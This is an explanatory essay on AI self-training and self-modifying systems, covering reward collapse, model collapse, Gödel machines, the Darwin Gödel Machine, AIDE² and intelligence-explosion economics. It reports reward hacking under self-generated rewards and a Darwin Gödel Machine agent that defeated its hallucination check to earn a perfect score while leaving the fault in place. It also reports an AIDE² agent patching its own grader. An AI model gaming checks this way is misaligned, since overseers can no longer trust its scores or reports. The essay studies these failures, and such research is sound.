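The method was tested on a model with one billion weights, using 100 school-level word problems at a time. Over 100 runs, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. Each run's best round averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round requires an answer key. Meta, the model's developer, reports 44.4% for the same model on the full test. The prompts differ, but the comparison suggests that much of the gain came from ability the model already had. On 200 questions not used in the procedure, accuracy rose from about 30% to 40%.

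In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues used a very small model to judge solutions to applied mathematics problems written by GPT-5, a far more capable model. When they asked GPT-5 for wrong but convincing solutions, the small model scored these higher than the honest ones. But a measure of how well solutions to related problems supported one another gave the honest solutions higher scores. This is encouraging, because the small model couldn't have solved the problems itself. However, GPT-5 was simply asked for false solutions, and a system trained to score well on this measure might learn to produce false solutions that support one another.

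The theory predicts two main ways to fail:

- The model's sense of what fits together may differ from what people want. Qiu and colleagues expect a small difference to do little harm to accuracy, but think that it could do unlimited harm to other properties, such as whether people can understand the answers.
- The system may work on too many questions about which its training data contain too little. The search for coherence can then overwhelm the little real knowledge it has, and accuracy can fall without limit.

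One objection to relying on coherence is that conspiracy theories are coherent too. Qiu and colleagues reply that a pretrained model has been trained on a huge amount of evidence, so most coherent falsehoods will conflict with some of that evidence. They add that people have usually exposed false ideologies by finding that they conflict with new observations. But a closed system gets no new observations, so this second point supports the objection. Coherence should work best where the training data already rule out tempting mistakes, and much less well at the edge of human knowledge.

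Their main theorem shows only that a prior close to the true source of the answers maximises a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. As they point out, the method with the best lower bound may not be the best method, and they did not compare theirs with the alternatives.

### Self-made signals against true answers

Qi and colleagues measured how much worse a model does when it relies on its own verdicts. The table gives results for the Gemma model with 4 billion weights, which trained on knight-and-knave puzzles with up to five people. The last column therefore shows how well it did on puzzles harder than any it trained on.

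| Training | Accuracy, all puzzles | Accuracy, 6–8 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 10.3% |
| Own verdicts, one round | 40.7% | 17.5% |
| Own verdicts, with revised solutions | 42.2% | 17.1% |
| Own verdicts, three rounds | 44.1% | 19.7% |
| Own verdicts on easy puzzles, then on harder ones | 44.8% | 20.6% |
| True answers, one round | 46.6% | 21.4% |
| Own verdicts on easy puzzles, then true answers on harder ones | 53.3% | 29.8% |
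| True answers on easy puzzles, then on harder ones | 53.3% | 28.2% |

The model doubled its accuracy on the hardest puzzles using its own verdicts instead of true answers, and nearly tripled it when it had the true answers. The figures for its own verdicts may be slightly too high, because they come from whichever of several agreement thresholds for accepting a verdict gave the best results.

The last two rows suggest that the timing of outside correction matters. In this experiment, replacing the true answers with the model's own judgments in the first stage, on easy puzzles, did not reduce final accuracy, but doing so in the second stage, on harder puzzles, reduced it a lot. When the model trained on true answers first and its own judgments second, accuracy ended between 45.4% and 48.0%, close to the 46.6% it had after the first stage.

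The model with 12 billion weights reached 52.8% by revising its own solutions, compared with 53.6% for one round of true answers. Qi and colleagues suggest that models may need true answers less as they get better at revising their work. This may be true, but the smaller model also came within two points of its result for one round of true answers, and a second round on harder puzzles widened the gap to more than eight points. The Qwen model with 7 billion weights gained only about 2 points from its own verdicts, compared with 13 from true answers.

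Gains were also small when the training problems included proofs and science questions with no automatic check. After training on 20,000 such problems, the 4-billion-weight Gemma model gained 1.6 points on one mathematics test and 2.9 on word problems involving tables, but lost 0.2 on simpler word problems. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't tell sound reasoning from plausible but flawed reasoning, though they had no answer key to confirm this.

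### Rewards that rise while accuracy falls

Further self-training can also undo earlier gains. He et al. trained a model on about 17,000 mathematics problems and rewarded it for answers that matched its own most common answer to each problem. At first it matched, and sometimes beat, a copy trained on the correct answers. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising.

In tests of five kinds of internal reward, with four settings adjusted for each, nearly every version eventually got worse. Even the most stable combination of settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems. Rewarding the model for the probability of its whole answer made the answers very short, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty per token made it repeat itself, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. A developer could stop training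 before the collapse, but couldn't tell from the internal reward when to do so.

Training was stable with 128 problems or fewer but consistently led to reward hacking with 512 or more. This is surprising because the number of problems shouldn't matter if training simply sharpened the model's answers to each problem independently.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation. Imagine *N* yes-or-no problems, each with its own tendency towards yes or no, and one general tendency that affects them all. The general tendency might be a slight preference for "yes". The log-odds *z<sub>i</sub>* of answering yes to problem *i* then change on average at the rate

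d*z<sub>i</sub>*/d*t* = (*η*/*N*) *F*(*z<sub>i</sub>*) + *ηλ*²⟨*F*⟩

Here *F* is the average push towards the majority answer, ⟨*F*⟩ is its mean over all problems, *η* is the size of a training step, and *λ* measures how strongly the general tendency affects each problem. The first term shrinks as *N* grows, because each problem gets a smaller share of the training. The second doesn't, because every problem contributes to the general tendency.

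If half the problems lean towards yes and half towards no, the pushes cancel and ⟨*F*⟩ is zero. But chance will upset the balance slightly. With three sampled answers per problem, the imbalance grows as long as the model gives its preferred answers less than about 79% of the time. Once it is surer than that, the imbalance shrinks. More problems mean that each takes longer to settle, so the imbalance has longer to grow. Collapse happens above a critical number of problems, roughly

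*N<sub>c</sub>* ≈ ln(1/*δ*) / (*λ*² ln[*F*\*/*F*(*a*)])

where *δ* is the initial imbalance, *a* is the initial confidence in log-odds, and *F*\* is the largest value of *F*. For a model that starts 62% sure of each answer, with *λ* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.01, this gives about 900 problems. Halving *λ* would raise it to about 3,600. Beyond the critical number, the model gives the same answer to everything and earns a perfect reward.

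Ding tested the idea on a small network of the type used in language models. Removing the shared tendency prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. Ding could use the theory to rank training runs by risk, but its yes-or-no predictions were no more accurate than always predicting collapse. Rewarding varied answers stopped the drift towards a single answer, but another shared drift replaced it and accuracy still suffered. The mechanism is plausible for large models, where shared tendencies are widespread, but these experiments don't show how much of their collapse it explains.

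Outside checks avoid this problem because a program that tests Countdown answers doesn't start accepting the model's mistakes. He et al. report preliminary evidence that rewards based on easy checks like this can keep improving a model without its performance rising and then falling.

### Models that train on models

Model collapse in the usual sense happens over several generations of models, each trained on text from the one before. Shumailov and colleagues described it in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). It involves no reward, and random sampling is enough to cause it.

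In the bent coin example, a learner starts with an estimate of 70% heads from ten real flips. It simulates ten flips of a coin with that chance, uses the new share of heads as its estimate, throws the old flips away, and repeats. The estimate drifts at random until all ten simulated flips come out the same, which takes about a dozen rounds on average. The estimate is then 0% or 100% and can never change again. A language model can lose rare words and unusual facts in the same way, because whatever is missing from one generation's sample is missing from the next generation's training data.

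Now keep the real flips, add each simulated batch to the pile, and estimate from the whole pile every time. The second batch makes up half of the pile, the third a third, and so on. Batch *k* therefore adds only 1/*k*² as much variance as the real flips did, and the total variance is at most

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = *π*²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the variance from the real flips alone. The typical error grows by at most 28%, however many rounds follow. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 pathway in avoiding model collapse*, derive the same limit for a large family of statistical models.

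Keeping the real data prevents collapse, but the simulated flips never make the estimate better than the ten real flips did. To improve the estimate, something has to select among the outputs using knowledge that the generator lacks or doesn't use. Qiu and colleagues also saw some runs collapse onto a narrow set of answers when they drew new answers only from prompts containing the latest ones, so they drew half of the new answers from the original prompt instead.

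### Mathematics in 2026, and fields without a checker

In early 2025 Byrnes wrote that AI hadn't yet proved any long-standing conjecture on its own, though he joked that this might already be out of date. By December 2026 AI had settled many such conjectures.

Mathematics suits AI systems partly because a program can check a proof. A system can propose proofs and learn from whether the proof assistant Lean accepts them. Checking takes seconds, even for a proof that would take a person years to find. One example, given by He and colleagues, is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that trained on millions of problems that software had translated into formal language.

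Proof checkers alone don't account for AI's success in mathematics, because they don't guide the search for a proof. Lean can confirm that an intermediate result is true, but not whether it leads to the theorem. A system that finds a long and difficult proof has probably chosen well among many true but useless steps, which takes something like judgement. Trying many approaches in parallel could replace some of that judgement, and a success alone doesn't show how much.

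These systems also learned from centuries of human mathematics, and developers commonly train such models on problems with known answers. Their success is good evidence that outside correction in training can produce judgement that works on new problems in the same field, but weaker evidence that a system could develop such judgement alone or keep improving it from its own discoveries.

Mathematics itself has parts that no program can check. Lean can't tell whether a proof gives anyone a better understanding of the subject.

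Byrnes lists moral philosophy, macroeconomics, military strategy, law and running a business among the areas with no perfect outside judge. He says a cynic might reply that these are exactly the areas where people have made no appreciable progress in fifty years. Byrnes sees some truth in this but thinks it is much too strong. If the cynic were right, an AI with human-level discernment would get stuck at the same point as people, but would reach it sooner.

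Judgement learned in mathematics might partly carry over to other subjects, since spotting a contradiction is useful in any argument. Byrnes notes that models trained on problems with known answers got better at new problems in science and mathematics, though he had heard that they got slightly worse at poetry. A system can also check parts of a legal or economic argument, such as calculations, quotations and short-term forecasts. The remaining judgements, such as which of two explanations of a recession is better, are harder to correct. A system that trains on its own verdicts about them may mainly learn to write what it rates as convincing.

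Researchers could test how far a system can learn without outside correction by asking it questions whose answers are known but which it hasn't seen answered, such as which psychology findings held up when other scientists repeated the experiments. They could record its predictions, let it think and train on its own conclusions for a month with no new data, and then ask the same questions again.

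## Systems that rewrite their own code

Self-modification, in which a system changes its own program, tools or training procedure, can be very easy. In seconds, the Countdown model could switch from 16 attempts per puzzle to 64. Knowing whether the change helps is much harder, because more attempts per puzzle means fewer puzzles for the same computing power.

Mistakes also matter more here than in ordinary learning, because a bad edit can damage the part of the system that makes the next edit, or the part that would have detected the damage. EURISKO introduced a bug whenever it edited its own control code. A researcher interviewed by Der Spiegel (2026) warned that the process may stop after one round if an AI can't tell whether what it has built is any good. A self-modifying system therefore needs a way to decide whether to accept an edit, and researchers have tried two, proof and testing.

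### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how mathematical statements can refer to themselves. It is a theoretical design. The machine has a lifetime of *T* steps, and at step *t* its goal is to maximise

*u* = E[ *r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*) ]

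where *r* is the reward at each step and E is the average over the ways the environment might respond. Time spent thinking has a cost, because it leaves less time for earning rewards.

The first version of the software contains an ordinary problem solver, which may be poor, and a proof searcher. It also contains axioms, which are statements that the machine takes as given. They describe its hardware, its own initial code, the rewards, and whatever its designers know about the environment. The machine then works as follows:

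1. The problem solver gets on with its task while the proof searcher runs alongside it.
2. The searcher tries out short programs, each of which can write a candidate replacement for the machine's software and build a proof about it. A program can extend the proof only with an axiom, a reading of the machine's own memory, or a conclusion that follows from earlier lines.
3. The machine checks whether the proof has reached a statement of the form "at time *t*<sub>1</sub>, switching to the replacement gives a higher *u* than carrying on as now".
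4. If it has, and *t*<sub>1</sub> has not yet passed, the machine hands control to the replacement. The replacement may rewrite all the software, including the proof searcher and the axioms.

"Carrying on as now" includes continuing to search, so the machine won't accept a small gain that rules out a larger one. Suppose it has 100 hours left and earns 1 point an hour, and its searcher would need 10 more hours to find a version that earns 2. It has already found a replacement that earns 1.1 points an hour but has no searcher. Switching would bring 110 points, while carrying on would bring 10 in the first 10 hours and 180 in the other 90, for a total of 190, so the machine keeps its present software. If the replacement kept the searcher, switching would bring 11 + 180 = 191 points, and the machine would switch as soon as it could prove this.

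Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite "globally optimal", but only relative to the axioms, utility function *u* and searcher that the machine started with. The machine may even replace *u* if it can prove that the replacement is better according to the old *u*.

### Why such proofs are rare

The search for a proof can take a very long time. In Schmidhuber's version, the searcher gives each proof-writing program *w* a share of its time equal to a probability *P*(*w*), which shrinks as the program gets longer. If *w* needs *f* steps to write its proof, the searcher needs roughly *f*/*P*(*w*) steps to find it. For a program of ten instructions drawn from a set of 50, 1/*P*(*w*) is about 10<sup>17</sup>. A computer that runs a billion steps a second would need about three years for every step the program takes. The machine could switch to a faster searcher after proving that the switch is worthwhile,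 but it would have to find that proof with the original searcher.

Some good rewrites can't be proved to be good. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms that is rich enough for arithmetic, and that a program could list, leaves some true statements unprovable. These can include statements about how well a program will perform. Schmidhuber replies that humans can't do much either where no proof exists. But people routinely change software without proof, keeping the changes that seem to help, and they are often right.

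The axioms are a bigger practical obstacle. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of adding a tool for running tests to an AI that writes code. Whether this seemingly useful tool helps depends on how developers trained the model and on the tasks it gets. A proof would need axioms about how a network with billions of weights responds to the tool, and about what people will ask the AI to do. Schmidhuber's machine can reason with probabilities, so its axioms don't have to predict everything. But they do have to get the probabilities roughly right, because a proof from false axioms doesn't guarantee that a change will help in practice.

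Schmidhuber expects some proofs to be easy. If a rewrite doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher and takes only a moment to carry out, it should be simple to show that it saves more time than it takes.

### Trusting a successor that uses the same logic

Even then, a faster searcher is worth having only if it later finds good rewrites. The reason to expect good rewrites is that the new searcher will act only on proofs, so the machine must establish that whatever the new searcher proves is true.

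Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff argued in 2013 that a system can't in general establish this about a successor that uses the same logic. They called the difficulty the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. The theorem applies to any formal system that covers basic arithmetic. If the system can prove "if *P* has a proof in this system, then *P* is true", then it can already prove *P*. With □*P* standing for "*P* has a proof in this system":

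if the system proves □*P* → *P*, then it proves *P*.

A consistent system can prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true" only when it can also prove *P* itself. This is surprising, because it seems that any sound system should be able to prove this for every *P*. But a system that could do so would prove "if 1 = 2 has a proof, then 1 = 2", and by Löb's theorem it could then prove that 1 = 2.

Now take an agent, A, that acts only when it can prove in some logic that the action is safe. It considers building a faster agent, B, which follows the same rule with the same logic. A would like to argue:

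1. B will take an action only if the logic proves that the action is safe.
2. If the logic proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore everything B does will be safe.

A can establish the first premise by reading B's code, but Löb's theorem prevents it from proving the second. A could get around this for one particular action by proving directly that the action is safe. To approve B this way, however, A would have to do the same in advance for everything B might do. There would then be little point in building B, because its purpose is to find good actions that A hasn't found.

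The same problem seems to affect the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber says that a proof in favour of one rewrite automatically covers all the later rewrites it leads to. Such a proof would have to establish this, but his claim doesn't show that the machine can find one when the new software relies on the same axioms.

There are several partial remedies:

- A can use a stronger logic than B, with an extra axiom saying that everything B's logic proves is true. B then needs a still weaker logic for its own successor, so an agent that starts with ten such axioms can pass on this kind of trust only ten times.
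- Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical constructions that avoid this visible weakening. One of them leaves the number of remaining generations unspecified, so that each generation can reason in the same form. They thought that this only partly solved the puzzle.
- An agent could settle for high confidence in its successor's proofs instead of certainty. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff left open how a self-modifying agent should make decisions on that basis.
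- Designers can fix the logic and the proof checker for good and let everything else change. The agent then never has to decide whether to trust a new reasoner, but it can't improve that part either.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues dropped the requirement for proof and tested each edit instead. Sakana AI, which worked on the system with a university laboratory, calls that requirement an "impractical assumption" in *The Darwin Gödel Machine*.

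Zhang and colleagues' system edits a coding agent, which consists of a language model and an ordinary program that supplies the model's prompts, tools and working routine. The agent rewrites this program, while the model's weights stay fixed. Rewriting the program is itself a coding task, so they assume that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself.

The system keeps an archive of agents. At first the archive holds a single simple agent, which can run commands and can view or overwrite whole files. Each round then has four steps:

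1. The system picks a parent from the archive. A high score raises an agent's chance and having many offspring lowers it, but the chance never falls to zero.
2. The parent examines logs of its own performance, proposes a new feature, and writes the feature into its own code to make a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks, starting with 10. Agents that do well go on to more.
4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

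The best agent on one benchmark descended from two agents that scored lower than their parents. A system that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot has programming exercises in several languages. They also ran versions with parts of the method removed.

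| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the fourth row, the original agent made every edit, which separates the effect of self-modification from that of ordinary search. The SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, and letting improved agents do the editing added another 11. Three runs of the full method on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the difference is probably not just luck, but Zhang and colleagues don't report repeated runs for the reduced versions.

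Many of the edits were ones a human engineer might make. One let the agent replace a single passage in a file instead of rewriting the whole file. Another had it make several attempts at a task and use a second model to choose the best.

Testing many agents and picking the highest score exaggerates progress. Suppose that 80 agents are equally good, each with a 40% chance of solving any given task. If each attempts 60 tasks, the luckiest will score about 55%. On SWE-bench, Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by testing the top agents on 200 tasks. On Polyglot, the best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used to select it but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored 14.2% on the full benchmark, so the agent did improve, but by about a third less than its score on the 50 tasks had indicated.

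Some of the improvement carried over to other models. The best SWE-bench agent evolved using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5%, while the starting agent scored 19.0%. When Zhang and colleagues ran the best Polyglot agent with those two models, it beat the starting agent by only 1.3 and 1.2 points, which is weak support for their claim that the improvements are general.

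### A perfect score without a repair

Zhang and colleagues also tried to use the method to stop Claude 3.5 Sonnet from making up tool use, which it sometimes did when it had a lot of text in its context. For example, it wrote out a successful test run without having run any tests. The researchers scored each agent from 0 to 2 on avoiding this, and hid the checking code from the agents while they edited themselves.

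In 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 by partly fixing the fault. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits, but it had defeated the check and left the fault in place. The second agent ranked higher by score, but the record of code changes showed that it had cheated. Agents cheated this way more often when they could see the checking code, so hiding the code reduced the cheating but did not eliminate it.

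Requiring proof would not have prevented this, because proof only protects against mistakes about whether an edit raises the measure, not against a bad measure. If a Gödel machine's utility function were this score, the second agent's edit would raise its utility, and the machine would be right to accept any valid proof of that.

### AIDE²

The startup Weco AI applied testing to agents that do AI research. It announced its system, AIDE², on 14 July 2026, according to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026). *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave a full account in September.

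AIDE² has an inner agent and an outer agent. The inner agent receives code, such as a program that trains a model, and keeps editing it to improve its score until the agent has spent a fixed number of dollars. The outer agent rewrites the inner agent's own program. Weco used its commercial research agent, which people had spent two years developing, as the outer agent, and a stripped-down relative of it as the first inner agent. The outer agent did not change during the run, so it was rewriting another agent rather than itself.

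The inner agent can see a public score as it works. The system grades each version of the inner agent by a private score on hidden data:

*g* = (*r*<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>2</sub> + … + *r<sub>n</sub>*) / *n*

where *r<sub>i</sub>* is the private score of the solution that the agent hands in for task *i*. A new version replaces the current one only if its *g* is higher. Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven of them, which raised *g* from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's human-tuned agent scored 0.749.

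Because the system had selected the new versions by *g*, Srikanth and colleagues also compared them on four benchmarks it had not used to select them. ALE-Bench contains optimisation problems from programming contests, MLE-Bench contains machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench contains research code. On WeatherBench 2, the agents had to improve a weather-forecasting program. Higher scores are better throughout, and the figures after ± are standard errors.

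| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | WeatherBench 2 | FML-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0% ± 0.9 |
| Version from step 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7% ± 1.2 |
| Version from step 85 (final) | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9% ± 1.1 |
| Human-tuned agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |

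The final version clearly beats the starting one. It also beats the human-tuned agent by a wide margin on ALE-Bench and WeatherBench 2. But on ALE-Bench the human-tuned agent did no better than the starting version, so it was a weak baseline there, and the weather result comes from three runs of a single task. On FML-Bench the two are level, and on MLE-Bench the difference is about the size of the uncertainty. Eight days of automatic editing at least matched two years of human work on these tests.

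The starting version always built on its best attempt so far and put its whole history into every prompt. The final version divided its effort among five strategies and included only short summaries of that history. On two of the benchmarks, its prompts were typically about 50 times shorter by the end of a run, which left more of the budget for further attempts.

Srikanth and colleagues had to separate these gains from several kinds of false ones. About a quarter of the rewrites that ran properly but were rejected had beaten the current version on the public score. Without the private score, the system might have adopted them.

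Luck is harder to rule out. The seven accepted rewrites raised *g* by about 0.011 each on average, and Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as noise, so some accepted rewrites may have done nothing. For example, the final version has a rule against choosing attempts with suspiciously high scores, but when the researchers replayed its runs, they found that the rule had never changed which attempt was chosen.

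The researchers also checked for false gains on a kind of task the system had not trained on, speeding up small routines that run on graphics chips. The agents tried to make each routine fast in isolation. The researchers then used the routines to train three neural networks, and counted a gain as false if the routine crashed or lost more than half of its speed-up. Across 38 cases, the starting version produced false gains in 55%, the final version in 32%, and the human-tuned agent in 39%. The selection process had not rewarded this improvement. The final version had only three fewer false gains than the human-tuned agent.

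One edit affected the grading itself. The private scoring script for one task crashed if any test case failed, and the final version of the agent included a patch that prevented the crash. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the patch repaired the fault instead of exploiting it. But the patch may account for some of the rise in *g*, and it shows that the inner agent's code could affect the grader that was supposed to evaluate it from outside.

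### Editing the editor

In both systems, people wrote the procedure that decides which agents to edit and which to keep. Zhang and colleagues kept theirs fixed to save computing power, because comparing whole search procedures could take far more runs than comparing agents. Srikanth and colleagues later put the version from step 47 in the outer, editing role, but could not tell whether it edited better than the human-tuned agent. It is therefore still unknown whether such gains compound.

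*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) names Gödel Agent and Hyperagents as systems that can edit even their own editing procedure. Gödel Agent does this by altering its own program while it runs, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). In *Bilevel Autoresearch* (2026), one research loop analyzes the code and records of another and writes new search methods for it.

Choosing which agent to edit is hard. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's coding score doesn't match well with its potential for further self-improvement. For example, an agent that scores 45% might have descendants that never pass 46%, while one that scores 40% might have descendants that reach 55%. This finding weakens the Darwin Gödel Machine's assumption that better coders are better self-improvers. Their system therefore judges an agent by how well its descendants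 perform.

### Proof and testing compared

| | Gödel machine | Darwin Gödel Machine | AIDE² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for keeping an edit | Proof that it raises expected utility | The new agent runs and can still edit code; scores guide later choices | Higher average score on hidden data |
| What this guarantees | The edit is an improvement, if the axioms are true | The agent did this well on these tasks | The agent did better on these tasks, apart from luck |
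| Main cost | A search that may never end | About two weeks of running agents for one benchmark | Eight days, with every version run on every task |
| What the system can't change | The parts of its memory that hold the clock and its inputs, including rewards | Benchmark, model weights, rules for the archive | Outer agent, models, tasks, rule for accepting edits |

The case for proof is strongest when a system will make very many edits. If each accepted edit has a 1% chance of doing hidden harm, the chance that all edits are harmless is 93% for seven edits but about 0.004% for a thousand. Testing can't easily bring the risk per edit low enough, whereas a proof covers every case that its axioms describe. To be 95% confident from testing that an edit causes a failure less than once in a million uses, testers would have to see about three million uses without a failure, and those uses would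 have to resemble future ones.

One argument for testing is that systems can recover from bad edits. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of agents, so people can return to an earlier one and see which change caused the problem. This works as long as the harm appears while someone can still recognise it, which is less certain when an edit has damaged the check meant to catch it.

The two approaches also overlap. Schmidhuber's machine can use its observations, including experimental results, as steps in a proof. It could then prove that an edit that did well in a thousand trials will probably do well in future, but only with an axiom relating past trials to future ones. Testing relies on the same assumption without stating it. On the testing side, Srikanth and colleagues cite a "statistical Gödel machine", which accepts an edit only when the evidence for it passes a statistical test.

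In all of these systems, people set the original measure of success. The Gödel machine comes closest to an exception, but it can adopt a new measure only if the change scores well under the old one. Some researchers have begun to relax this reliance on a fixed measure. Srikanth and colleagues mention a "Red Queen Gödel machine", in which the evaluators evolve along with the agents they score. That could keep the tests hard as the agents improve, but something must then judge whether the new evaluators are better than the old ones.

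## When each improvement speeds up the next

A system can succeed at improving itself and still improve slowly. AIDE² took eight days to find seven rewrites worth accepting, and nobody knows whether its final version would find the next seven faster. If each version found improvements faster than the one before, progress could speed up without extra help from people.

### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the classic argument for runaway progress in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It runs roughly as follows:

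1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines even better than itself.
4. Those machines could do the same, and so on.
5. Therefore there would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

The third step doesn't quite follow from the first two. A machine that designs better than any person might still be unable to improve on its own design. Even if it can, the argument doesn't establish how fast the improvements come.

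A machine might take a year to design a successor that works 10% faster. If the next improvement is 5% harder to find, the successor needs 1.05 ÷ 1.10 = 0.95 years to find it, and progress speeds up. If it is 30% harder, the successor needs 1.18 years, and progress slows down even though each machine is better than the last. Good's conclusion therefore also depends on the premise that the returns to research don't diminish faster than ability grows.

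### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about whether one AI system could pull far ahead of the rest of the world by improving itself. Yudkowsky thought that a small project could build an AI that went from modest to vastly superhuman ability in weeks or even hours. He pointed out that fairly small changes to an ape's brain had enormously increased what humans could do. People have since improved their tools and institutions, but not the basic design of their brains. An AI that could redesign itself would also get better at making further improvements.

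He also argued that such a loop should either stall quickly or accelerate. Steady progress would need returns to diminish at just the right rate to cancel the growth in ability, and he saw no reason to expect that coincidence.

Hanson replied that innovation mostly consists of many small advances made in many places. Farming and industry each made the world economy grow much faster, but no tiny group took over the world either time, because others copied, traded and made advances of their own. He thought the same would probably happen with AI. One project could outrun everyone else only if its private improvements outweighed those of the rest of the world combined.

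One of his examples was Douglas Engelbart, the computing pioneer whose team demonstrated the mouse and linked documents in 1968. Engelbart had his team use its own tools to build better tools, which he called bootstrapping. The tools were good, but his team did not get far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky answered that the loop was too weak, because the tools sped up only a small part of the work and the team's brains stayed the same.

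Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about where a mind's power comes from. Hanson stressed accumulating a great deal of knowledge, and wrote approvingly of Cyc, Lenat's later project in which people entered facts by hand. Yudkowsky stressed a few deep insights about design. Language models give each view some support. A general learning method did far better than entering facts by hand, but it needed an enormous amount of human text, a lot of money and many improvements by different groups. None of this shows how strong the loop is once AI systems do a large share of the research.

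### The condition for acceleration

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the missing premise measurable. It defines self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up while outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power for training, stay fixed.

Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. If 1% more fertiliser produces 0.3% more wheat, the elasticity of wheat to fertiliser is 0.3.

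Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. Let *Ȧ* be the pace at which *A* rises, and *C* the capability of the resulting AI. Progress speeds itself up when

*ε*(*Ȧ*, *A*) + *ε*(*Ȧ*, *C*) × *ε*(*C*, *A*) > 1

where *ε*(*x*, *y*) is the elasticity of *x* to *y*. The first term is the direct effect of past progress on new progress. It tends to be low when the easy ideas have gone. The product is the loop through AI, in which more efficient algorithms make a more capable model and the model then helps to find better algorithms.

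Here are two cases with invented numbers. In both, the direct elasticity is 0.5, and a 1% rise in efficiency makes the AI 0.4% more capable. In the first, a 1% rise in capability increases the pace of discovery by 0.8%, so the total is

0.5 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.82

and the acceleration fades. In the second, AI is more useful to research, and a 1% rise in capability increases the pace of discovery by 1.4%:

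0.5 + 1.4 × 0.4 = 1.06

This loop accelerates. The growth rate is *Ȧ*/*A*, so it rises only if a 1% rise in *A* raises the pace of improvement, *Ȧ*, by more than 1%. If *Ȧ* rises by only 0.82%, improvement is faster but the growth rate falls.

Suppose that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year in each case and the elasticities never change. In the first case, each doubling takes 13% longer than the one before, and ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement, take almost 19 years. In the second, each doubling takes 4% less time, and ten doublings take a bit over 8 years. If nothing stopped the second process, efficiency would become infinite after about 25 years.

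Yudkowsky claims that a loop of self-improvement either slows to a stop or accelerates, and he is right that steady exponential growth requires a total of exactly 1. But when the total is close to 1, the slowdown or acceleration is gradual, and for several years it would be hard to tell which was happening.

In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct elasticity has been well below 1, so keeping growth steady has taken more and more researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies that found the same for software and AI algorithms when no other loop is counted. For AI progress to sustain its own acceleration, the loop through AI capability probably has to make up the difference.

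### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues put numbers on the condition using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They estimate that multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to the index. They also estimate that algorithmic efficiency and total research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so research effort must grow as fast as efficiency to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. A 6.5-point gain must therefore also multiply research effort by at least 2.7, or about 15% more effort per point.

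The observed figure comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025 it wasn't clear that AI made engineers any faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain in output. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, and labour is only one input to research, so the true return may have been lower than 9% per point. But the 9% is an average over a period when the return was apparently rising. If AI had doubled output over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last 4, the average would still be 9%, but the return over those last 4 would be about 19% per point.

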